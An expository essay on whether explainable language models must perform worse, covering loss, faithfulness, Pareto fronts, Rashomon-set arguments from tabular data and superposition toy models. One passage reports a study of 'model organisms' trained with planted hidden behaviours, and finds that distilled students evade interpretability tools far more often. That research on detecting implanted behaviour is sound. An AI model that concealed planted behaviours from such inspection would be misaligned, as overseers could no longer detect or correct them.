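# Performance and explainability in language models: when they trade off and how to train for both

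## Performance, explainability and what a trade-off between them means

A language model's performance is how well it does its task. Its explainability is how far people can obtain a true and understandable account of why it produced a particular output. Many researchers call this "interpretability" instead, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the two words interchangeably. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude perform well on a wide range of work, but their developers understand very little of how they arrive at their answers. Researchers disagree about whether models must be this hard to understand to perform well, or whether they are hard to understand because of how people currently train them.

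### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in existing text.

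The penalty for a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token. The loss is the average penalty. For a text of N tokens, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i. The unit is the nat. A model that gave the real token a probability of 1 would pay nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. A loss of 2 nats is what a model would get by giving the real token a probability of about 13.5% every time. Lower is better, though no model reaches zero on ordinary text, because most sentences could go on in several ways.

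Few users care about loss directly, so developers also report test scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or programming problems it solves. Two models with the same loss can get different test scores, so an explainable model may match an ordinary one on loss but score lower on tests, or match it on tests but have a higher loss.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that list, and the running total is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner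 workings of networks, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

This additive form helps anyone who wants an explanation, since it lets them credit each part with its own contribution to the total.

An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the network computes for each input are called activations. After the last layer, the output layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final list of numbers by a list stored for that token. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities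 of 67%, 24% and 9%.

Anyone with a copy of the model can look up all of these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they mean. A neuron that responded only to the word "blue" would be easy to interpret, but Barez and colleagues describe many neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as a pattern spread over many neurons. A leading explanation for the neurons' mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers also look for circuits, which are parts of a network that are each sufficient for one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) isolated a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 connections in a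 small model trained on Python code. The circuit determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another encodes which kind, and an attention component copies the kind forward to the end of the string.

### Explanations that are true and explanations that sound true

A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not trained to be explainable. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is about sport, from the model's activations. Built-in explainability comes from the architecture or the training objective. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by whether the explaining parts lie on the path of the computation, so that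 changing them directly changes the output. A layer of named concepts that every prediction must pass through meets this test. A probe fails it because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, it can show that information is present in the activations even when the model does not use it.

Post hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, and a probe does not reduce its performance. But *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, reports that explanation techniques often add computation and in some cases lower task performance. The survey counts prompting a model to write out its reasoning as one of these techniques.

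Built-in explainability doesn't guarantee a true account either. Jacovi and Goldberg call it "merely a claim" until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, which some researchers took to be explanatory in itself until later studies cast doubt on that. Verification has to test faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model actually computes. This is different from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that led to the output.

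Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. The system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result. The highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, so better decisions by users are not evidence that explanations are faithful.

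Madsen and colleagues propose checking faithfulness by intervention. If an explanation attributes 1.5 points of a token's logit to the concept "sport", removing that concept from the computation should lower the logit by 1.5, within a stated tolerance. They add that training must have prepared the model for such removals, because otherwise the logit may change only because the model is in an unfamiliar state. An explanation that passes this test may still account for a small part of what the model does, so coverage, the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, should be reported alongside faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify the model and so lose information. They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree instead of as a yes or no.

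### Dominance and the Pareto front

The usual way to compare models on two scores at once is dominance. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it for any number of quantities to be minimised. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every quantity and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates. The five invented models below are scored on loss and on the number of connections in the circuit that explains a typical behaviour. Lower is better on both.

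| Model | Loss (nats) | Size of explanation (connections) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 900 | on the front |
| B | 2.3 | 300 | on the front |
| C | 2.3 | 500 | dominated by B |
| D | 2.6 | 400 | dominated by B |
| E | 3.5 | 20 | on the front |

C has the same loss as B and a larger explanation, so there is no reason to prefer it. A team that has built D can improve on both measures by moving to B, which has a loss 0.3 nats lower and 100 fewer connections. From B, the team has to choose between performance and explainability. Moving to A lowers the loss by another 0.3 nats but adds 600 connections, while moving to E removes 280 connections but raises the loss by 1.2 nats.

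A trade-off in the strict sense exists only along the front. If one model had both the best performance and the best explainability, it would make up the whole front and there would be no trade-off. A team that improves both together has shown that its earlier model was not on the front, but not whether further gains will require a trade-off. Finding that an explainable model performs worse than an opaque one is also inconclusive, because somebody may yet build a model that dominates them both.

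Being on the front doesn't make a model a good choice either. Model E is nearly useless, yet nothing in the table dominates it. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes the same problem in automated searches that score predictive models on error and size, where a tiny model that is too inaccurate to be useful can survive for many rounds.

The front also moves when more models become attainable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a network's weights to be zero. When they allowed fewer non-zero weights in a network of a given size, circuits became smaller but the loss got worse, which is a move along the front. Circuits and loss both improved when they enlarged the network and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, so the front itself moved.

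### Three claims about the cost

People who say that explainable models perform worse may mean that they perform worse today, that they must perform worse when given the same amount of computation as other models, or that they must perform worse however much computation they are given. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The explainable models built so far perform worse than ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs report a far smaller gap for Steerling-8B, which routes its predictions through named concepts. Its average test score is within roughly 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These figures seem contradictory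 mainly because the two teams mean different things by an explanation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues use sparse circuits to trace a behaviour down to single weights, whereas Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand their whole model.

The claim that explainable models *must* be worse at equal compute covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented. It needs an argument that explainability uses up something that performance also needs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues make this kind of argument for one family of methods, holding that networks with zeros scattered through their weights are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. The size of such a gap can be stated as a compute multiplier, the number of times more computation one model needs to match another's loss. Explainability may also require extra computation during the search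 for a model. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a case in which a simple logical formula fits the data but is computationally intractable to find, while finding a larger and less readable one is tractable.

The strongest claim is that no amount of compute would let an explainable model catch up. This would be true if some tasks required computations that no explanation short enough for a person to follow could describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues mention this as a pessimistic possibility but do not argue for it. The claim implies a gap at equal compute, but the reverse does not follow. If ten times the compute closed the gap, explainability would require more compute but would still be compatible with any level of performance.

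### A threshold to meet or a quantity to improve

These claims don't specify how explainable a model has to be. One way to settle that is to treat explainability as a constraint by setting a threshold that a model must meet. If the limit is 350 connections, only B and E in the table above qualify, and the choice would be B, which performs 0.3 nats worse than A. If the limit is 1,000 connections, A also qualifies, so the constraint doesn't reduce performance.

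Dziugaite and colleagues study constraints of this sort in general, for programs that sort inputs into two classes. They assume that somebody has marked some of the classifiers under consideration as interpretable, by whatever standard, and compare learning with the whole set to learning with only that subset. The best classifier in the subset can at most match the best in the whole set. (Whether such ties are common is the question behind the so-called Rashomon argument.) However, learning from limited data seldom finds the best classifier. Suppose the best classifier in the whole set makes 5% errors, but the learner fits quirks of its data and ends up with one that makes 9%. The best interpretable classifier makes 6%, but because fewer candidates happen to fit those quirks, the learner ends up with one that makes 8%, so the constraint improves performance.

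The alternative is to treat explainability as an objective to improve alongside performance. The simplest way is to add a weighted explainability term to the loss. This rewards improvement beyond any threshold but sets no minimum, so training may give up a lot of explainability for a little performance if the weights in the loss favour it.

Published descriptions do not always distinguish constraints from objectives. Madsen and colleagues call interpretability a "constraint of the training pipeline", yet their training adds weighted interpretability terms to the ordinary loss, which makes it largely an objective. Their architecture does impose one true constraint, that every logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and an unexplained remainder. The weighted terms, rather than this constraint, discourage a large remainder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues enforce a hard limit on the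 number of non-zero weights at every training step. That number is only a measurable proxy for the explainability they want, and they measure the size of the circuits afterwards.

### The two positions

Some researchers argue that a model must perform worse if people are to understand it. They reason that a network free to use any computation will learn ones that predict well but that nobody can follow, so restricting it to structure people can read must make it weaker or more expensive.

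Others hold that models are opaque because their developers train them for prediction alone and look for explanations afterwards. They argue that if developers build explainability into the architecture and training from the start, a model can be understandable and still perform as well as an opaque one, or almost as well.

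## The argument that explainable models need cost nothing

The claim that accuracy and explainability conflict is older than today's language models. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) made it in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, with decision trees as his main example. A decision tree is easy to follow because it is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, with a prediction at the end of each branch. A random forest combines perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness, and predicts whatever most of them predict. Breiman compared the two on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. On a data set of letters, its error rate was 3.4%, against 12.4% for a single tree. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called the conflict the Occam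 dilemma and advised statisticians to go for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later included a chart of this conflict in its call for proposals for the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. The chart shows a curve on which learning methods that perform better are less explainable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objected that the curve was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale. She asked whether it would be fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a neural network from 2018.

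She also objected that the chart seems to assume a fixed data set. Analysts look at a model's results, correct the data and try again, which they can do better with a model they understand. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance far more by interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate models it found were sparse ones with meaningful variables.

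Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes a similar objection to Breiman's grades. CART grows a tree by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best one, so the B applies to CART and not to decision trees in general. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. She also thinks Breiman found his dilemma partly because the only other simple models he considered were linear ones, which are too rigid for most real problems.

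### Many models that are nearly tied

Rudin's main argument against the Occam dilemma starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. An analyst who wants the best linear model using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

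The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a class F whose loss is within a margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. If the best model has an error rate of 10% and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error rate of 11% or less. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and its size is the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model instead. Showing that the Rashomon set contains an interpretable model is enough to show that there is no trade-off, even if nobody has found that model yet.

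Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give conditions under which the set of models that perform almost as well as the best must contain a simple one. They consider a complex class of models, such as all linear models, and a simpler class inside it, such as scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. The distance between two models is the size of the difference between their outputs, averaged in a suitable way over the inputs. A ball of radius δ around a model contains every model in the complex class within distance δ of it.

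Their theorem assumes that the simpler class approximates the complex one well, so that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that similar models have similar losses. For any two models f and g and any data point z,

|ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(g, z)| ≤ K · ‖f − g‖

where K is a fixed number. Suppose K is 1, the margin ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.02. Take a model whose loss is 0.03 above the best. Moving a distance of 0.02 away from it adds at most 0.02 to the loss, so the whole ball around the model lies in the Rashomon set. By the approximation assumption the ball contains a simple model, which is therefore in the set too. If several balls fit in the set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model. The number of simple, accurate models is therefore at least the number of balls that fit, and a larger Rashomon set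 has room for more.

Both assumptions are needed. If the simple models are clustered in one part of the complex class, the Rashomon set may contain none of them. If the loss is not smooth, a simple model can be very close to an accurate one and still perform badly.

Semenova and colleagues also consider a case in which the simpler class is a random sample from the complex one. With 100,000 complex models, of which 1% are in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 is enough for a 99% chance that their performance guarantee holds. If only 0.1% are in the set, the sample has to contain 5,156. They concede that nobody would choose simple models at random, and that this version of the argument depends on losses over all possible data, which nobody can compute. Most of their other conditions are also hard to verify. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the same data.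 If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth looking for a simple model.

### Where the ties come from

A Rashomon set may also be small. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), large ones tend to arise when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two identical inputs can have different outcomes. Two loan applicants with the same records may behave differently, for instance, because one of them loses a job. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, explain how noise leads to simpler models:

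1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample of data to another.
2. Performance on the training data then becomes a poorer guide to performance on new data, so overfitting is more likely.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best one. This fraction is the Rashomon ratio.

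If the Rashomon ratio is large, an even simpler class probably also contains a good model, by the argument about balls. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* proves that adding noise to the input variables raises the ratio for a standard form of linear regression. The full argument is less rigorous than this proof because it depends on how analysts respond to overfitting.

### Evidence from tabular data

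The evidence comes mostly from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful variable. Rudin and colleagues use a data set from the credit-scoring company FICO. It contains 23 variables about people's credit histories and records whether they defaulted on a loan. FICO released it for a competition to explain opaque models, whose organisers believed that no interpretable model could be accurate on it. Rudin and colleagues report the accuracy of seven types of model, averaged over ten test splits. The averages ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for an interpretable model that combines several small risk scores. An eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%. Each average had a margin of around two points either way, so most of the differences could easily be chance. A decision tree with seven end points, which took 8.1 seconds to find, was about 72% accurate.

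These models used the data differently. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the loss of the boosted trees (a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees) by 18%, but raised the loss of the interpretable risk model by only 1%.

A more famous comparison involves COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin's 2018 paper compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives. This shows that a short list can match a long questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because it does not compare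 a simple learned model with a complex one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it.

Semenova and colleagues have broader evidence, from 52 public data sets. They raised the maximum depth of decision trees or the maximum degree of polynomials, and recorded the training error of the best model at each step. In all 52 cases the error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. But they compared trees only with other trees, and polynomials only with other polynomials, so the results don't show that either would match a neural network.

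Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO, told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin argues, based on evidence since then, that such results are the norm for noisy tabular data.

### What a restriction costs and what it saves

To explain why a restriction to simple models can improve accuracy, Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a learned classifier into two parts:

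error of the learned classifier = lowest error in the class + (error of the learned classifier − lowest error in the class)

The approximation error is the lowest error of any classifier in the class, and restricting the class can never lower it. The estimation error is the amount by which the learned classifier's error exceeds that minimum. It comes from fitting quirks of the sample, and restricting the class can lower it. If a learner picks the classifier that does best on the training data, its estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and true error for any classifier in the class. Removing classifiers can shrink that gap but cannot widen it.

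An interpretable model is more accurate than an unrestricted one when the restriction lowers estimation error more than it raises approximation error. In the earlier example where the interpretable classifier won, approximation error rose from 5% to 6%, while estimation error fell from 4 points to 2. Dziugaite and colleagues place the Rashomon result among the cases where approximation error rises much less than estimation error falls. Their account also covers the opposite case, in which the simple class can't describe the data well, so papers that report a trade-off and papers that report none may both be right.

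The benefit of restricting the learner depends on how much data there is. With more data, the training error becomes a better guide to the true error and the estimation error of an unrestricted learner shrinks, but the approximation error stays the same.

### Problems with little noise

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, which she defines in her 2025 paper as problems whose outcome is random given the input. Predicting arrests or loan defaults is noisy, but recognising a chair in a photograph is not, because the same photograph always has the same correct answer. She puts computer vision and natural language processing in the non-noisy group and accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate there.

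Breiman's comparison of forests and trees partly fits this division. On the diabetes data, the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time and a single tree 25.3%. The gap was much wider on the letters, which a good model can nearly always identify. The data set on types of glass fits less well, since the forest had an error of 22.0% and still beat the tree by more than eight points. But that data set had only 214 examples, and too few examples can also cause a high error rate.

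A lack of noise doesn't always lead to a trade-off. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method performs well because the classes are far apart. But they also say that the Rashomon set can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the labels without noise. This applies when someone tries to explain a finished model by approximating it with a simpler one, because the labels are the finished model's outputs, which contain no noise. The simpler model will generally be less accurate. Rudin's argument therefore supports building interpretable models from the start, but not approximating opaque models with simple ones afterwards.

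### Whether the argument carries over to language

Some language tasks, such as telling whether a sentence is in French, are as free of noise as Rudin supposes. But predicting the next token is noisy by her own definition. After "She ordered a", the next word could be "coffee", "taxi" or "pizza".

This kind of noise does not produce ties as readily as it does in loan decisions, because language models have to get the probabilities right and not just the most likely answer. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q the model's, the expected loss is

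L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, is the uncertainty in the text itself and is the same for every model. D(p‖q) is the extra loss from wrong probabilities and is zero only when q equals p. If "coffee" follows some context 70% of the time and "tea" 30%, a model that gives these same probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61 nats, while a model that gives 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.76. Both would guess "coffee", so they would have the same accuracy. The 0.15-nat difference in loss could be hard to detect on a small sample of text. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, so they have much less reason to choose a simpler class of model because of noise than an analyst with a few thousand loan records does.

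The theorem of Semenova and colleagues also assumes that the loss has an upper limit. A language model's loss has no such limit, because it grows indefinitely as the probability the model assigns to the actual token approaches zero. A developer could impose a limit by setting a minimum probability for every token.

The approximation assumption is a much bigger obstacle. It requires a class of simple models that can closely match everything the good complex models do. Rudin is thinking of models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and nobody has found a class of such models that approximates a language model. Steerling-8B has named concepts, but it is still a large neural network.

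One of the approximation results that Semenova and colleagues list illustrates the difficulty. It applies to functions that are constant on each piece of the input space, such as decision trees. With N pieces and d input variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces. That is about a thousand times as many for 10 variables and a million times as many for 20. A language model's input may contain thousands of tokens. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real problems can be far easier. For example, seven pieces were enough for the FICO data, which has 23 variables. Language could also have some simple structure, but the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect it.

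### Networks that behave alike but differ inside

A weaker version of the argument, which doesn't depend on a small class of models, is that many networks may have nearly the same loss, and some may be easier to explain than others, for example because they have less superposition (overlap between features). If so, a developer could choose a more explainable network without giving up performance. Rudin made a related claim in 2018, that some forms of interpretability can be built into computer vision models without losing accuracy.

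This version of the argument requires that networks with the same behaviour differ in how explainable they are. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this for single behaviours in *The Model Organism Lottery*. A model organism is a language model that researchers train to show an odd behaviour so that they can check whether interpretability tools find it. The team built 61 model organisms from two small open models with about a billion parameters each. Some had learned eight false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food whenever food came up, and others brought up submarines in any military context.

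For each behaviour, the team used seven training methods. They trained some models on example conversations, some on documents describing the behaviour, and others on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each of these came in two versions, with and without unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh method, which the team considers more realistic, they worked the behaviour into the data from one of the base model's original training stages. They then adjusted the training so that models with the same target behaviour showed it about equally often when prompted. Nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the seventh method's model.

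The team then applied four tools for reading a model's activations, including the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well the tools worked varied widely between models that showed the same behaviour equally often. The seventh training method usually produced some of the models hardest to read, but no other method produced models that were consistently easier or harder to read across behaviours and base models.

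The biggest difference came from distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The team trained 96 students, each starting from a different base model than its teacher. Using activation oracles, an investigator that didn't know the answer identified the behaviour in the directly trained models 41.1% of the time. It succeeded only 16.3% of the time in students of those models, although they showed the behaviour about as often. In students whose teachers were trained with DPO, it succeeded 5.6% of the time.

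Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance in training. The team retrained the cake-baking models with the training data in different orders, and the results barely changed. But these were the only models they checked this way, and they were hard to read whatever the method, so the check is less reassuring than one on the other behaviours would have been.

These results are good evidence that behaviour alone doesn't determine how easily people can read a network, but weaker evidence that a more readable network need not perform worse. The team matched its models on one planted behaviour, not on overall loss or test scores, so a more readable model may have been worse at other things. They also measured readability by whether a tool could find that one behaviour, usually by comparing the model with the one it came from. A network could pass this test even if people couldn't understand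 almost anything else it does.

Developers also need a way to find the most explainable network among those that perform equally well. For small decision trees, Rudin and colleagues describe an algorithm called TreeFARMS that lists every tree with a low enough error, so a person can browse the list for one they like. They cite similar algorithms for additive models and scoring systems. A developer cannot list all the language models with nearly the same loss, since producing even one takes a full training run. The training itself therefore has to produce an explainable network, and nothing in the Rashomon argument guarantees that it can do so without raising the loss.

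## Why explainable representations can use up a network's capacity

Training a network to be explainable could raise its loss because networks seem to save space by letting features overlap, and people find overlapping features hard to tell apart. If every feature had its own neuron, the network would be easier to read but would hold fewer features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough that the saving can be worked out by hand.

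### A toy model of superposition

The input is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature has a probability S, its sparsity, of being absent, in which case its strength is zero. Otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then tries to recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

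The matrix W holds m numbers for each feature, which can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space. The compressed list h is the sum of the arrows of all the features present, each scaled by its strength. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the two point the same way, and adds a fixed number b, the bias. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error:

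L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. This loss measures how badly the network recovers its input, so it is not in nats.

At most m arrows can all be at right angles to one another. If the network represents more than m features, some arrows overlap, and the presence of one feature makes others look slightly present too. This is interference. Without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

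Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the penalty for leaving features out and the second is the penalty for interference. Elhage and colleagues explain that overlap never pays in this version, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU makes overlap cheaper because it erases negative interference. A slightly negative bias can erase small positive interference as well.

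### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has five equally important features to represent as arrows in two dimensions. It could keep two at right angles and drop the other three, or arrange all five as a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. For simplicity, let every arrow have length 1 and every feature have strength 1 when present.

If only one feature is present, the pentagon recovers it perfectly. Its two neighbours each get 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) when they should get 0. The two features further away get −0.81, which the ReLU turns into 0. The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or 0.19. If the network had dropped three features, the error would be 0 for a feature it kept and 1 for a feature it dropped, which averages 0.6 across the five features.

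The pentagon does much worse when two features that aren't neighbours occur together. Each lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.19, and the absent feature between them gets a reading of 0.62, so the error is 1.69. If all five features are present, the arrows cancel out and the network recovers nothing.

The better arrangement therefore depends on how often features occur together. The table gives the average error over all combinations of features. The pentagon has no bias, while each dropped feature is always read as its average strength, the best guess available.

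| Chance that each feature is present | Error from dropping three | Error from overlapping all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.18 |

When features are rare, overlapping them cuts the error by about two thirds. The advantage disappears once each feature is present about a third of the time.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on five features of different importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones as arrows at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, and their arrows pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

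Training can also tune the biases and the lengths of the arrows, so overlap can add less loss than in the table. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact formula for the loss when features are so rare that only one occurs at a time. For five features with strengths between 0 and 1, the simple pentagon has a loss of 0.064 and the tuned one 0.016, while dropping three features gives a loss of at least 0.17. With six features, a hexagon has a loss of 0.048, compared with 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves out the sixth. The paper also reports that training tends to start with simple, high-loss arrangements and then jump to more complex ones with lower loss.

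Many features of language occur far less than 1% of the time. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models store facts about some of their own team, though the team's names probably make up fewer than one in a million tokens. Penalising large activations could remove superposition from their toy models, but it raised the loss. They expect removing superposition from real networks with a fixed number of neurons to worsen performance substantially.

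A network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several, until all of them did.

### What superposition does for larger models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used nearly the same toy model to study how the loss falls as the network's width, m, increases. The networks had up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. An extra training step controlled the overlap. It either shrank every arrow, so that roughly the most common features were represented (weak superposition), or pulled every arrow towards length 1, so that all the features were represented (strong superposition).

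Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network leaves out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss of a network of width m is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, the network must be 32 times as wide to halve the loss.

Under strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps. When far more than m arrows spread out as evenly as possible in m dimensions, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m, or about 0.001 for 50,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions. The loss is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the network's width, m, halves it. Liu and colleagues found this relation for a wide range of frequency distributions, and the loss fell even faster when a few features were much more common than the rest. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

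To check this on real language models, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the list of numbers that the output layer stores for it as its arrow. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. The arrows overlapped, and the average squared overlap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/m. Liu and colleagues then fitted the prediction loss with the formula

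L = C / m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on the model's size. They found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Strong superposition predicts a value of 1. Weak superposition predicts a much lower one, because α for token frequencies is close to 1.

The match is good, but the evidence is indirect because wider models usually have more layers too, and some of the improvement must come from what those layers compute. Liu and colleagues argue that the part of the loss that depends on the layers probably falls at a similar rate, but they don't know its formula. A more direct test would be to train language models of the same width with different amounts of superposition.

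If they are right, preventing overlap would make a model worse and reduce how much it gains from being wider. They suggest that developers should encourage superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. This would improve performance but make neurons harder to read.

### How many of the overlapping connections help

If features share space, some of the connections between them should be side effects of the sharing. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output using only a few active features at a time. They then calculated the strength of every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights".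 The transformer can't set these weights independently, because the connections all pass through a residual stream only 256 numbers wide.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other connections usually cancel it out.

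Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the average loss. Most of the weights mattered very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

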